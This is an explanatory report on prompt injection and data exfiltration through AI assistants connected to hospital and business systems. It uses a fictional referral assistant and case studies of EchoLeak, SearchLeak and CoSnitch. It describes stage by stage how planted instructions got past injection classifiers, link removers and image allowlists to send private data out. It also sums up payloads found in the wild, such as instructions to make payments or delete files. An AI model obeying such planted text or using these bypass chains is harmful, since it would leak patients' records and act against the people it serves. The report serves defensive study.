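# Security risks of connecting AI models to business systems: prompt injection, data leaks and ransomware in hospitals and other critical services

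## How language models are connected to an organisation's data and tools

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Organisations first used these programs mainly as chatbots. An employee typed a question, read the answer and decided what to do with it. Businesses, including hospitals, now connect language models to their mail, files and records, and let them act through other software, so a model can complete an office task from start to finish. These connections create security risks that a stand-alone chatbot does not have, because people outside the organisation write much of what the model reads, and because a mistake can now lead directly to a wrong action. In a hospital, the data are medical histories, and the actions can determine which patients a doctor sees that week.

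### From text to action

A language model works only from what it learned in training and from its context, which is all the text it is given at one time. The context usually begins with the application developer's instructions, which set out the model's job and rules. The user's request follows, and the application may add documents. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens, with markers where each part begins.

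Documents usually enter the model's context through retrieval, in which the application searches the organisation's files or records and copies in the best matches. When a model answers a question about a patient's kidney function, the information normally comes from laboratory results that a search program has just retrieved, not from the model's training. People often omit this step when they say that a model "has access to" a database. The search program's permissions limit which records the model can reveal.

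A tool is a software function that the model can call, such as one that sends an email or changes a record. To call it, the model writes a short piece of text in an agreed format, giving the function's name and the values to fill in, such as a recipient or a date. Ordinary software then reads that text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's context. A connector is a link between the model and another system that has its own login rights and stays open between requests. A single connector to a mail system may provide separate tools for searching, reading and sending messages.

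An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to finish a task, choosing each step based on the last result. Note-taking software is a borderline case. It records a consultation, uses a model to turn the transcript into a clinical note, and files the draft for the doctor to sign. The model's text enters the patient's record, but the software is not an agent because the model doesn't choose any of the steps. The software would be an agent if the model could also decide to order a blood test that the doctor mentioned.

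### The referral assistant

Armitage (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks*, writes as a British general practitioner about agents that could process incoming clinical letters, arrange investigations and schedule consultations. Suppose a fictional hospital builds something similar for its referral office, where clerks handle requests from outside doctors for specialist appointments. The assistant has these inputs, rights and outputs:

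| Function | Inputs | Rights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read incoming post | Letters from outside doctors, patients' messages, attachments | Assistant's own account: read the referral inbox and patient portal | None |
| Search patient records | Notes, test results, medication lists, scanned letters | Clerk's login: read every record open to that clerk | None |
| Draft replies | Anything in the context | None | Text for the clerk or the email tool |
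| Book appointments | Free slots in clinic diaries | Assistant's own account: add, move and cancel bookings | Changed diaries |
| Send email | Addresses and text from the model | Assistant's own account: send from the department's mailbox | Messages to any address, inside or outside the hospital |

Much of the input is untrusted content, meaning text, images or files that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered. The term implies no suspicion of the sender. A letter from a practice that the hospital has dealt with for twenty years is still untrusted, because the referral office cannot know who else had access to that practice's mailbox. A search of an internal system can also return untrusted content. The hospital controls its patient record database, for example, but the database holds scans of outside letters and messages that patients typed.

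Now let a clerk ask the assistant to deal with a referral that arrived this morning.

1. The clerk signs in with her own hospital login and types the request. The software joins it to the developer's instructions and a list of the available tools, then sends the whole to the model. The model runs on a supplier's computers, which the software reaches through the hospital's account with that supplier.
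2. The model calls the tool for reading post. The software opens the referral inbox under the assistant's own account and copies the letter into the context. Words from outside the hospital have now reached the model.
3. The model calls the record search, using the patient's name and date of birth from the letter. The software runs the search under the clerk's login and adds the results, possibly with older outside letters among them.
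4. The model compares the letter with the record, judges how urgent the case is and calls the booking tool. The software changes the clinic's diary under the assistant's own account.
5. The model drafts a reply to the referring doctor and a confirmation for the patient. Drafting needs no further login.
6. The model calls the email tool, and the software sends both messages from the department's mailbox, again under the assistant's own account. The clerk sees a short summary of the work.

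In this basic form, no one approves the booking or the emails beforehand. After each step, the software sends the model the whole context again, plus the newest result. The outside letter is therefore still in the model's input when the model fills in an email's recipient address, several steps after the letter was last needed.

### Whose login the assistant uses

Authentication establishes which person or program is making a request, and authorisation determines what it may do. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that business software has long combined the two in a user account with a role. This mostly works for people, who take one action at a time and can explain what they meant, but an agent chains actions across applications faster than anyone can review them.

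The referral assistant searches records using the clerk's login, an arrangement called delegated access. This limits the assistant to records the clerk can open, but it can open all of them, even though its task concerns only one patient. Unless the software marks its own actions, the audit log will also show the clerk's name beside searches she never made.

The assistant has its own account for the inbox, the diaries and the email, which IT departments call a service account. This makes the log clearer. However, because the account serves every clerk, it tends to hold whatever rights any of them might need, so a clerk may obtain something through the assistant that she could not get with her own login.

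When the model runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital's text passes through them. If the hospital buys the whole assistant as a finished service, the supplier may also hold the connectors' credentials, so an attacker who broke into the supplier's systems could reach the hospital's mailbox and diaries.

Hospitals use all these arrangements. Brinsa cites a survey for Imprivata, which sells identity and access software to healthcare organisations. In clinical workflows, 35% of the organisations surveyed ran agents under clinicians' delegated logins, 16% used only service accounts, and 46% used both. A clinician's login gives access to much more than a clerk's. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, warns that agents with broad access to records, billing and communications could remove information, change passwords or modify doctors' orders.

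According to a summary by Imprivata (2026), the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body, treats an agent with excessive permissions in patient records as equivalent to a compromised insider. The comparison seems right about access, but outsiders can gain control of an agent differently. To exploit a human insider, they have to recruit, blackmail or fool someone, or steal a password. To exploit an agent, they may only need to plant text that makes the model follow instructions its developer and user did not intend, which is called prompt injection.

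### What hospitals use, and how many run agents

Most American hospitals now use language models in some form. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals to an American Hospital Association survey that ran from April to October 2025, weighted to represent the country. It found that 77% used generative AI, the category that includes language models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) had found 31.5% for 2024. The rise is probably smaller than those two numbers suggest, because the earlier paper covered only AI integrated with the electronic patient record. On that narrower measure the 2025 figure is 61%, which is still close to double the figure for the year before.

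The most common of these uses is taking notes from recorded consultations, at 73% of hospitals. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) found it in nearly two-thirds of hospitals that use Epic, the leading American record system. In 42% of hospitals, AI drafts messages for the patient portal, the website where patients and clinicians write to each other. If the draft answers a patient's question, the patient's own words enter the model's context. AI suggests billing codes from the patient's chart in 45% of hospitals, and 30% use it to prepare requests for an insurer's approval before treatment.

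Richwine and colleagues also give 53% for scheduling and 53% for simplifying or automating billing. The survey classes both uses as predictive, with examples such as forecasting missed appointments or a patient's likelihood of paying. A statistical model can make these forecasts without reading or writing any prose, so neither figure measures how common language models are in this work, or how common it is for an assistant to book appointments by itself, like the fictional one above.

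These tools come from many suppliers. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from the developer of their record system. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft portal messages, 77% relied solely on the record system's developer, while 83% of hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot got it entirely from other sources. A hospital with several suppliers may have to manage several connectors, each with its own credentials.

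Surveys from 2026 show use at a similar level. Over 80% of the 1,692 physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* in January and February used AI professionally, mostly for documentation and summaries. The market research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives at 120 health systems and found that 75% of the systems had at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

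The evidence on agents is much weaker, and Richwine and colleagues did not count them. The widely cited figure comes from the Imprivata survey, for which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 American health security and AI officials. Of their organisations, 28% had agents in production and 44% were piloting or testing them. Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, adds that another 21% planned to deploy agents within twelve months. Imprivata sells software for controlling agents' access, so it gains if hospitals believe that agents are already widespread. Brinsa points out that the survey's account of its method omits the fieldwork dates, how respondents were recruited, the response rate and the questionnaire.

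Another of the survey's results gives some reason for caution. Pennic reports that agents were involved in 33% of clinical workflows, but only 28% of the organisations had any agents in production. If the 33% is an average over all the organisations, respondents must have counted pilots or simpler software, or guessed.

Other counts are far lower. In Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness*, a summary of research published in January 2026 with The Health Management Academy, 3% of respondents had deployed agents in live workflows and 43% were piloting or testing them. Microsoft sells AI to hospitals too, so it has no obvious motive to understate demand. KLAS Research, which studies healthcare software and is neither a security vendor nor a model supplier, had more than 3,000 respondents in 2025. Only 17 specifically mentioned agentic AI and one organisation reported using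 it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*. That may be an undercount if KLAS relied on respondents to bring up agents themselves.

The Imprivata and Microsoft surveys report almost the same figure for pilots (44% and 43%), but their figures for live use differ ninefold. Some of the gap may be real growth during 2026, but much of it probably comes from different definitions of agentic AI. ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* reports that the Ponemon Institute, in a survey across industries, described agentic AI as able to decide, act and "learn on its own". Read strictly, that would exclude the referral assistant, whose model does not change from one letter to the next. Under that definition, 15% of respondents reported full adoption and 23% partial adoption. For hospitals, the safest estimate is that a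 large majority use language models, well over a third have tried agents, and between a few per cent and a quarter have agents in daily work. Tools that staff use without approval would add to these figures, and a survey sent to the IT department will miss many of them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security protects three properties of data and systems, and the referral assistant can damage each of them.

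Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can obtain it. The assistant breaches confidentiality if it emails a patient's psychiatric history to an address that appeared in an incoming letter, and the disclosure cannot be undone once a stranger has read the message.

Integrity means that information is correct and changed only with authorisation. Suppose a letter falsely states that a patient's chest pain has resolved, and the assistant books a routine appointment when the record called for an urgent one. Nothing has leaked and every system is running, but the diary is wrong and the clinic will act on it. The patient would face the same delay if the model had misread an accurate letter, but an attacker can choose the patient and repeat the attack.

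Availability means that people can use systems and data when they need them. If the assistant gets stuck in a loop and fills every free slot with duplicate bookings, the clerks cannot book real patients until someone deletes the duplicates. Deleting a genuine appointment harms both integrity and availability, because the diary is now wrong and the patient has lost the slot.

The remedies also differ. If someone notices the fault, a backup can restore the diary, but it cannot make the leaked psychiatric history private again. Switching the assistant off stops a leak or a run of false bookings, but the office then has to work without it.

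## Prompt injection and why models mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer and user did not intend. It can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application's input box, so the text overrides only the developer's intentions. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a letter, a web page or a calendar entry. The referral assistant faces mostly indirect injection, because only clerks type requests to it, but anyone who can write to the hospital can put text in its context.

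The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit body that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. OWASP's definitions, which Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (2026) repeats, include accidents, where an innocent sentence happens to change what the model does. Security companies also use the term for any text that someone planted to change what a model does, even if no model ever followed it. Such text is only an attempted injection, and the difference matters a great deal when companies report attacks by criminals.

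People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, in which a user deliberately gets a model to break the rules its maker trained into it, for example by wrapping a forbidden question in a fictional scene. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the planted instruction may break none of the maker's rules, since sending an email is an ordinary task for an assistant. Attackers can combine the two. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections they collected from public websites.

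Poisoning training data is a different attack, in which the attacker alters the text a model learns from. The flaw becomes part of the model and reaches every customer. Injection leaves the model unchanged and works only while the planted text is in the context, although an assistant that keeps notes may save the text and read it again later. Injection is also much easier. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), who introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, point out that it requires almost no control over the model and less technical skill than planting a hidden trigger in one.

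Ordinary phishing deceives a person into clicking a link or giving up a password. Criminals have long sent calendar invitations that link to fake login pages, but these fail if the recipient ignores them. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found a tool that instead puts instructions for an AI assistant in the invitation's agenda. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so the assistant may read the agenda while summarising the day, even if the recipient hasn't opened anything.

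### Hard cases from the referral office

Suppose a letter from an outside practice ends with "please send results to this address". This is an instruction in untrusted content, but the assistant should usually follow it, because replying to the referring doctor is part of the job the clerk gave it. If injection is defined as "instructions hidden in data", this letter would wrongly count as an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) challenge that definition for much the same reason in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*.

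Now suppose that a fraudster forged the letter and owns the address, so the same words send the results to a stranger. Whether this is injection depends on what the hospital had told the assistant to do. If the assistant was supposed to use only addresses from the hospital's directory, and the letter made it use another, this is injection, because the model followed an instruction that nobody at the hospital intended. But if the hospital had told it to take addresses from letters, the assistant did its job on false information, which is fraud. A clerk with the same rule would also have sent the results, and so would a model that never confused data with instructions.

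Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this dependence on delegation with 4,200 pairs of business emails, each pair identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply, and in the other it did not. The researchers ran every email under two user requests, one asking only for a summary and one asking for replies. Whether a reply was right therefore depended on the user's request, which could not be determined from the email. Two injection filters made by Meta, which examined only the email, did about as well as chance at telling the versions apart.

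A patient can write "mark this urgent" on the portal, but the patient doesn't get to decide whether the referral is urgent. The assistant is working correctly if it treats the message as a fact about what the patient wants and judges urgency from the symptoms. If it marks the referral urgent because the patient told it to, that is prompt injection, even if the patient is honest and frightened. A patient who invents chest pain to get an earlier slot has instead supplied false data. The assistant may book the wrong appointment as a result, but it has followed only the clerk's instructions.

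A scanned letter may contain pale text that a clerk overlooks but software reads. If that text makes the assistant cancel a clinic, it is a prompt injection. Visible text can do the same, and some hidden text is harmless, such as the image descriptions that web pages carry for blind readers, so concealment is better treated as evidence of injection than as part of its definition. A doctor seldom has a reason to write something that only a machine will see, so a hospital could reasonably set aside a letter with hidden text for a person to check.

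### From a translation trick to planted web pages

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to write something else, and the model followed it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with an old attack on databases. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) called it a security exploit and not just a curiosity. Within days users tried it on a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup had released, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. They got the bot to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president.

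Greshake and colleagues studied what an outsider, rather than the user, could make an AI assistant do. They built test applications on GPT-4 with simulated search, email, an address book and a memory. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever web page the user had open. They could steer it with instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. In one session, Bing Chat got a researcher posing as a journalist to reveal a name, then offered a link designed to send that name to the attacker. The planted text specified only the goal, and the model generated the conversation without further instructions. The simulated email assistant forwarded planted instructions to its owner's contacts, as a computer worm would.

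Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks succeeded, and they tested the email attack on prepared messages rather than a real mailbox. But they report that many of the attack texts worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Products were slow to improve. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day in the first half of August 2025, showing injection flaws in products including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

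### Why SQL injection has a cure

SQL is the language software uses to send commands to a database. A hospital's website might ask a visitor for a surname and paste the answer into a command that looks up appointments. If the software joins the visitor's text directly to its own, an attacker can enter characters that end the surname and begin a new command. The database runs both commands, and the attacker's may expose or delete everything the database holds.

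A parameterised query prevents this. The software sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the slot. The database treats that text as a value and never as a command, however cleverly the attacker words it, so the programmer does not have to anticipate or recognise attacks.

In 2022, Willison hoped that language models might get something similar, with separate parameters for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately, and that injection through the data field still worked. Separate fields achieve little if the software merges them into one sequence before the model processes them. In April 2023, Willison added that a real equivalent looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

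In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a fix. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data as separate operations. In a language model, however, "there is only ever 'next token'", and every word in the context may affect which token that is.

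The referral assistant's job also makes prompt injection harder to prevent. A parameterised query is safe because the database can store a value such as a surname without understanding it, and the value never affects which command runs. The assistant has to understand the referral letter and let its contents affect what happens next, or it could not send a heart patient to a heart clinic.

### The confusable deputy

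Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone who lacks its privileges can get it to use them on their behalf. For example, a hospital print server might be able to open any file and print whichever one a member of staff names. A porter who has no right to open the payroll file could then get the server to print it. The server can prevent this by checking the porter's own rights first, which is possible because each request identifies its sender.

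David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". An outside doctor has no right to move another patient's appointment, but the assistant does, and a letter from the doctor may cause it to do so. The print server's check is hard to apply here because the model processes the clerk's request and the doctor's letter together, and keeps no dependable record of which one caused the booking.

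The NCSC's account is more careful than some of the headlines about it. David C predicts that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. The NCSC advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less harmful, chiefly through fixed limits outside the model, and to consider not using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL, which websites adopted long before most of them protected it. A decade of break-ins followed before safer defaults made SQL injection rare.

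### Whether anyone can eliminate it

The argument that nobody can eliminate injection has four premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing in the model's architecture enforces the difference between them.
3. Training gives a model tendencies, not guarantees.
4. Attackers can reword an attack without limit.

If all four hold, some wording will eventually get through. Each of them is open to challenge.

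A model can represent instructions and data differently even when a product merges them into one sequence, as today's products do. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Normally the word "send" gets the same numbers whether a clerk or a stranger typed it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this by taking the numbers for each data token two at a time and rotating every pair by 90 degrees. "Send" in a letter then differs from "send" in a request from the model's first layer onward. The surrounding software decides which text is data, so a letter's contents can't change its label. Without any training on attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45% to 36% on another.

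An architecture can mark the difference between instructions and data, but enforcing it is harder. David C gives the example of ARM processors that tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the separation. In ASIDE, the model receives the tag, but how it uses the tag still depends on training, which is why attacks became rarer but did not stop.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof for models that lack enforced separation. It assumes that half the text comes from a trusted source and half from outside, and that an ideal observer must guess the source of each piece from the model's internal numbers. The observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − D), where D is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. D is 0 if their numbers follow the same pattern and 1 if they never overlap. At D = 0.98, even the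 ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time, so perfect prevention inside such a model would require no overlap. A rotation like ASIDE's may remove the overlap at the input, and the proof would then not apply there. However, even a model with perfect information about where a sentence came from can still act on that sentence.

Training might make a model ignore planted instructions often enough for a hospital's needs, but training against familiar attacks may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model that researchers had trained to resist injection. On a well-known collection of planted instructions, neither SecAlign nor the original model sent any of the emails the attackers wanted. But when the user had asked only for a summary, and an email falsely claimed that a reply was authorized, SecAlign replied 88% of the time and the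 original 54%.

Attackers can word an injection in endless ways, but only a limited number of those wordings may work. A defence can also check the action instead of the wording, for instance by refusing every email to an unlisted address. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit for filters that rewrite inputs before the model reads them. If similar inputs get similar rewrites, and safe inputs pass through unchanged, the filter cannot make every output safe. In a series of inputs that shade gradually from safe to unsafe, the filter leaves all the safe ones unchanged. Because similar inputs get similar rewrites, it must also leave the one on the boundary unchanged, and it can change those just beyond only a little.

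This result guarantees only that borderline inputs survive, and those may do little damage. The proof assumes that small changes in the input never cause sudden jumps in the filter's output, so it doesn't seem to cover a filter that blocks a suspicious letter outright. It also doesn't cover changes to the model itself.

The forged letter in the referral office is a better reason for pessimism than either proof. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that an attacker can always make a claim that would, if true, make the action appropriate. A hospital that rejects all such claims will also reject true ones. But their argument holds only while the assistant has only text to rely on. A phone call to the practice or a directory of confirmed addresses would settle many cases.

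Hospitals employ clerks even though clerks fall for forged letters, so it is fair to object to demanding perfection from a model. But the comparison makes models look somewhat safer than they are. An attacker may be able to buy access to the same product, rehearse in private until a letter works, and then send it to every hospital that has the product. Clerks differ from one another and can warn each other about an odd letter.

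Injection might become rare enough to tolerate even if nobody can eliminate it. Suppose the hospital's assistant reads five hostile letters a year, and each has a 1% chance of working. The hospital can expect one successful attack every twenty years on average. But if one determined attacker sends 300 different versions, each with an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cutting the chance per letter to one in 100,000 reduces that probability to about 0.3%.

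Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raised their success rate against one email assistant from under 1% to 96.7% by adapting their messages. The rate a hospital measures this year may also not hold next year. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. The acceptable rate depends on how much damage one success can do, and leaking a psychiatric history to a stranger is much worse than producing a silly summary.

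### What attackers have tried outside research

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each. It searched for known phrases, had a language model judge the intent of each hit, and checked the results by hand. Many of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or requests that AI systems stay away. Some site owners only wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context. A small number of instructions aimed to steal data, and others tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts. It found little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods published by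 researchers.

The security company Forcepoint reported ten cases from live websites in the same month. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes text meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, donate through a payment link, delete files or reveal a secret key. Other examples were much less sinister. One asked for a poem about corn if the assistant declined to discuss the page, and another asked for the word "cows" in every summary. The text that asked for a secret key also mentioned a "flag", the usual word for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise, so it may have been written for one.

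Sewani's evidence consists of text on web pages. Sewani names no agent that obeyed it and no victim who lost anything, so it doesn't support the conclusion that every case ends with "a real-world action". In the press, Freestone (2026) went further in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, writing that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks "being executed against production AI systems", when both companies had documented only attempts.

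Khodayari and colleagues come closest to measuring what such text can do. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,400 injections. More than 4,000 were meant to protect personal information or copyright, about 3,100 to detect AI visitors, and only 13 to steal data. The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. Small models followed the planted text in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Rates were much lower when the models also received the page's structure, which shows that a passage is hidden. A hospital that converts letters to plain text may discard the same clues. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed subtler attacks like the forged letter.

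Some of the attempts clearly come from criminals. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers injection on live websites. According to Proofpoint, one example was a scam page whose code contained text meant to get the page past an AI system that reviews advertisements. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

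*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was among the reports in August that criminals were building injection tools. The reports were based on research that Proofpoint published in July. Proofpoint found sellers on closed criminal forums advertising programs that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. A sample PDF passed every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, but Proofpoint doubts that an assistant would read the part of the file that held the instructions. It calls the techniques "still experimental" and suggests that most criminals have not switched because deceiving people still works so well.

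None of these primary reports names an organisation that lost data or money to injection. In this material, the best-documented successful attack outside research is still the one on a Twitter bot in 2022, which did little more than embarrass a startup. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because Google and Khodayari's team could search public web pages, but nobody can search hospitals' mailboxes in the same way. If a planted instruction did succeed in the referral office, the log would show an ordinary email from the assistant's account, with nothing to connect it to the letter that caused it.

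## How injected instructions carry data out of an organisation

Exfiltration is the deliberate transfer of data to an attacker outside the organisation, as would happen if a planted instruction made the referral assistant email a patient's history to a stranger. "Leak" is a broader term for any disclosure to someone not entitled to the data, including an accidental one. Injection and exfiltration can also occur separately, since an attacker could plant an instruction to cancel a clinic without taking any data, or use a forged letter to obtain test results without any injection.

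An attacker who breaks into a hospital's network has to find the valuable files and get them out unnoticed. If the hospital uses an AI assistant, injected instructions can make this trusted software do both, without the attacker logging in to anything. The assistant retrieves data under an employee's login, the model picks out the valuable parts, and an ordinary function sends them out.

### The three conditions

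Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

1. The assistant has access to private data.
2. It is exposed to untrusted content.
3. It can communicate outwards in a way that could carry the data.

Theft requires more than any one of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, or the ability to send information out. An assistant that searches patient records and shows the results only to the clerk has private data, but no outsider can steer it and nothing it writes leaves the hospital. A program that summarises public web pages reads text from outsiders, and a hostile page may cause a false summary, but the program has no private data to leak. A program that posts visiting hours on the hospital's website sends information out, but it holds no private data and reads no text from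 outsiders.

Products tend to meet all three conditions because customers want the features that require them. An email assistant would be of little use if it couldn't read incoming mail, look things up or send replies. A single mail connector can meet all three, since a mailbox holds private messages, accepts text from anyone and sends text to anyone. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read public problem reports, which anyone can file. It could also open private code and publish proposed changes.

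An organisation can also create this combination without intending to. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to tools from different makers, and Willison objects that it encourages people to mix those tools. A hospital might buy an inbox reader from one supplier and a records search from another, then add a tool for sending messages. Each tool could be safe on its own. A supplier can fix a flaw in its own product, but it can't control what the hospital connects to it. The referral assistant meets all three conditions in its basic form, because it reads letters from outside, searches records under the clerk's login and sends email.

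### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, responds to an employee's question by searching material that the employee can open, including mail, stored files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees can ask it questions, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that an outsider could use it to extract data by sending one email. They reported the flaw to Microsoft, named it EchoLeak and published it that June. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study that draws on it. The attack had six stages.

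1. **Arrival.** The attacker's email sat in the employee's mailbox, possibly unread. When the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to concern, retrieval copied the email into the context beside internal documents. The researchers improved their chances by making one long email relevant to many common office questions.
2. **The injection filter.** Microsoft checked incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections. The email got through because it read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI.
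3. **Selection.** Copilot followed the planted instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's site.
4. **Link removal.** Copilot normally deleted links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. A less common notation survived. At this point, the attacker still needed the employee to click.
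5. **Automatic loading.** The researchers then replaced the link with an image. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the request includes the full address, so the data would leave without a click.
6. **The list of approved sites.** Copilot's page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on it, but a service belonging to Microsoft Teams was, and that service would fetch other addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

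The email also got Copilot to leave it out of the sources it cited. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning that it required no mistake by the victim. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question, which could be about an unrelated matter. The attacker could steal only what was in Copilot's context at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents retrieved for it. A question about annual leave would therefore put less at risk than one about a patient's complaint.

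The classifier looked for text that resembled known injections, the link remover looked for links written in one notation, and the browser checked whether the first destination was approved. None of these three protections checked whether private data was being sent outside the organisation.

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for attacks in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. In Ravia's view, an email from outside should not be able to relate to internal data at all. That principle fits EchoLeak well, but as a general rule it would stop the referral office from working, because the assistant has to open the record of the patient named in a genuine referral letter. A workable rule would have to distinguish a letter that identifies one patient from a letter that makes the assistant look for the most sensitive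 data it can find.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of injection "being weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. The attack worked on a real product, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and his list of examples goes back to ChatGPT in April 2023. According to Ravia, earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at hostile material or severely limited what an attacker could take, while EchoLeak had neither restriction.

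### SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak

A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address containing a search query. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot's company search opened and followed the query as instructions. It searched the employee's mail and put what it found into the address of an image. Filters that check a link's destination would have allowed this one because it led to Microsoft.

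Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image code in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the approved list. Bing then fetched the attacker's address to analyse the supposed image. In the demonstration, the attack stole an email's subject line. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes, which often stay valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

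Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but the flaw scored 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale, because the victim had to click.

SearchLeak has features of both direct and indirect injection. The attacker wrote the text, but it reached Copilot through the field meant for the employee's query. A defence that treated everything Copilot retrieved as untrusted would still have accepted these instructions as the employee's.

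Varonis' *CoSnitch*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, which Microsoft sells to consumers. Business versions were not vulnerable, according to breached.company. The attack also began with a click on a link that ran the attacker's text as soon as the page opened. Copilot could then search any apps the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. It sent out the results by fetching a web address that contained them, so the attack needed no image. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the researchers worked out much of this by asking Copilot why it had refused their earlier requests.

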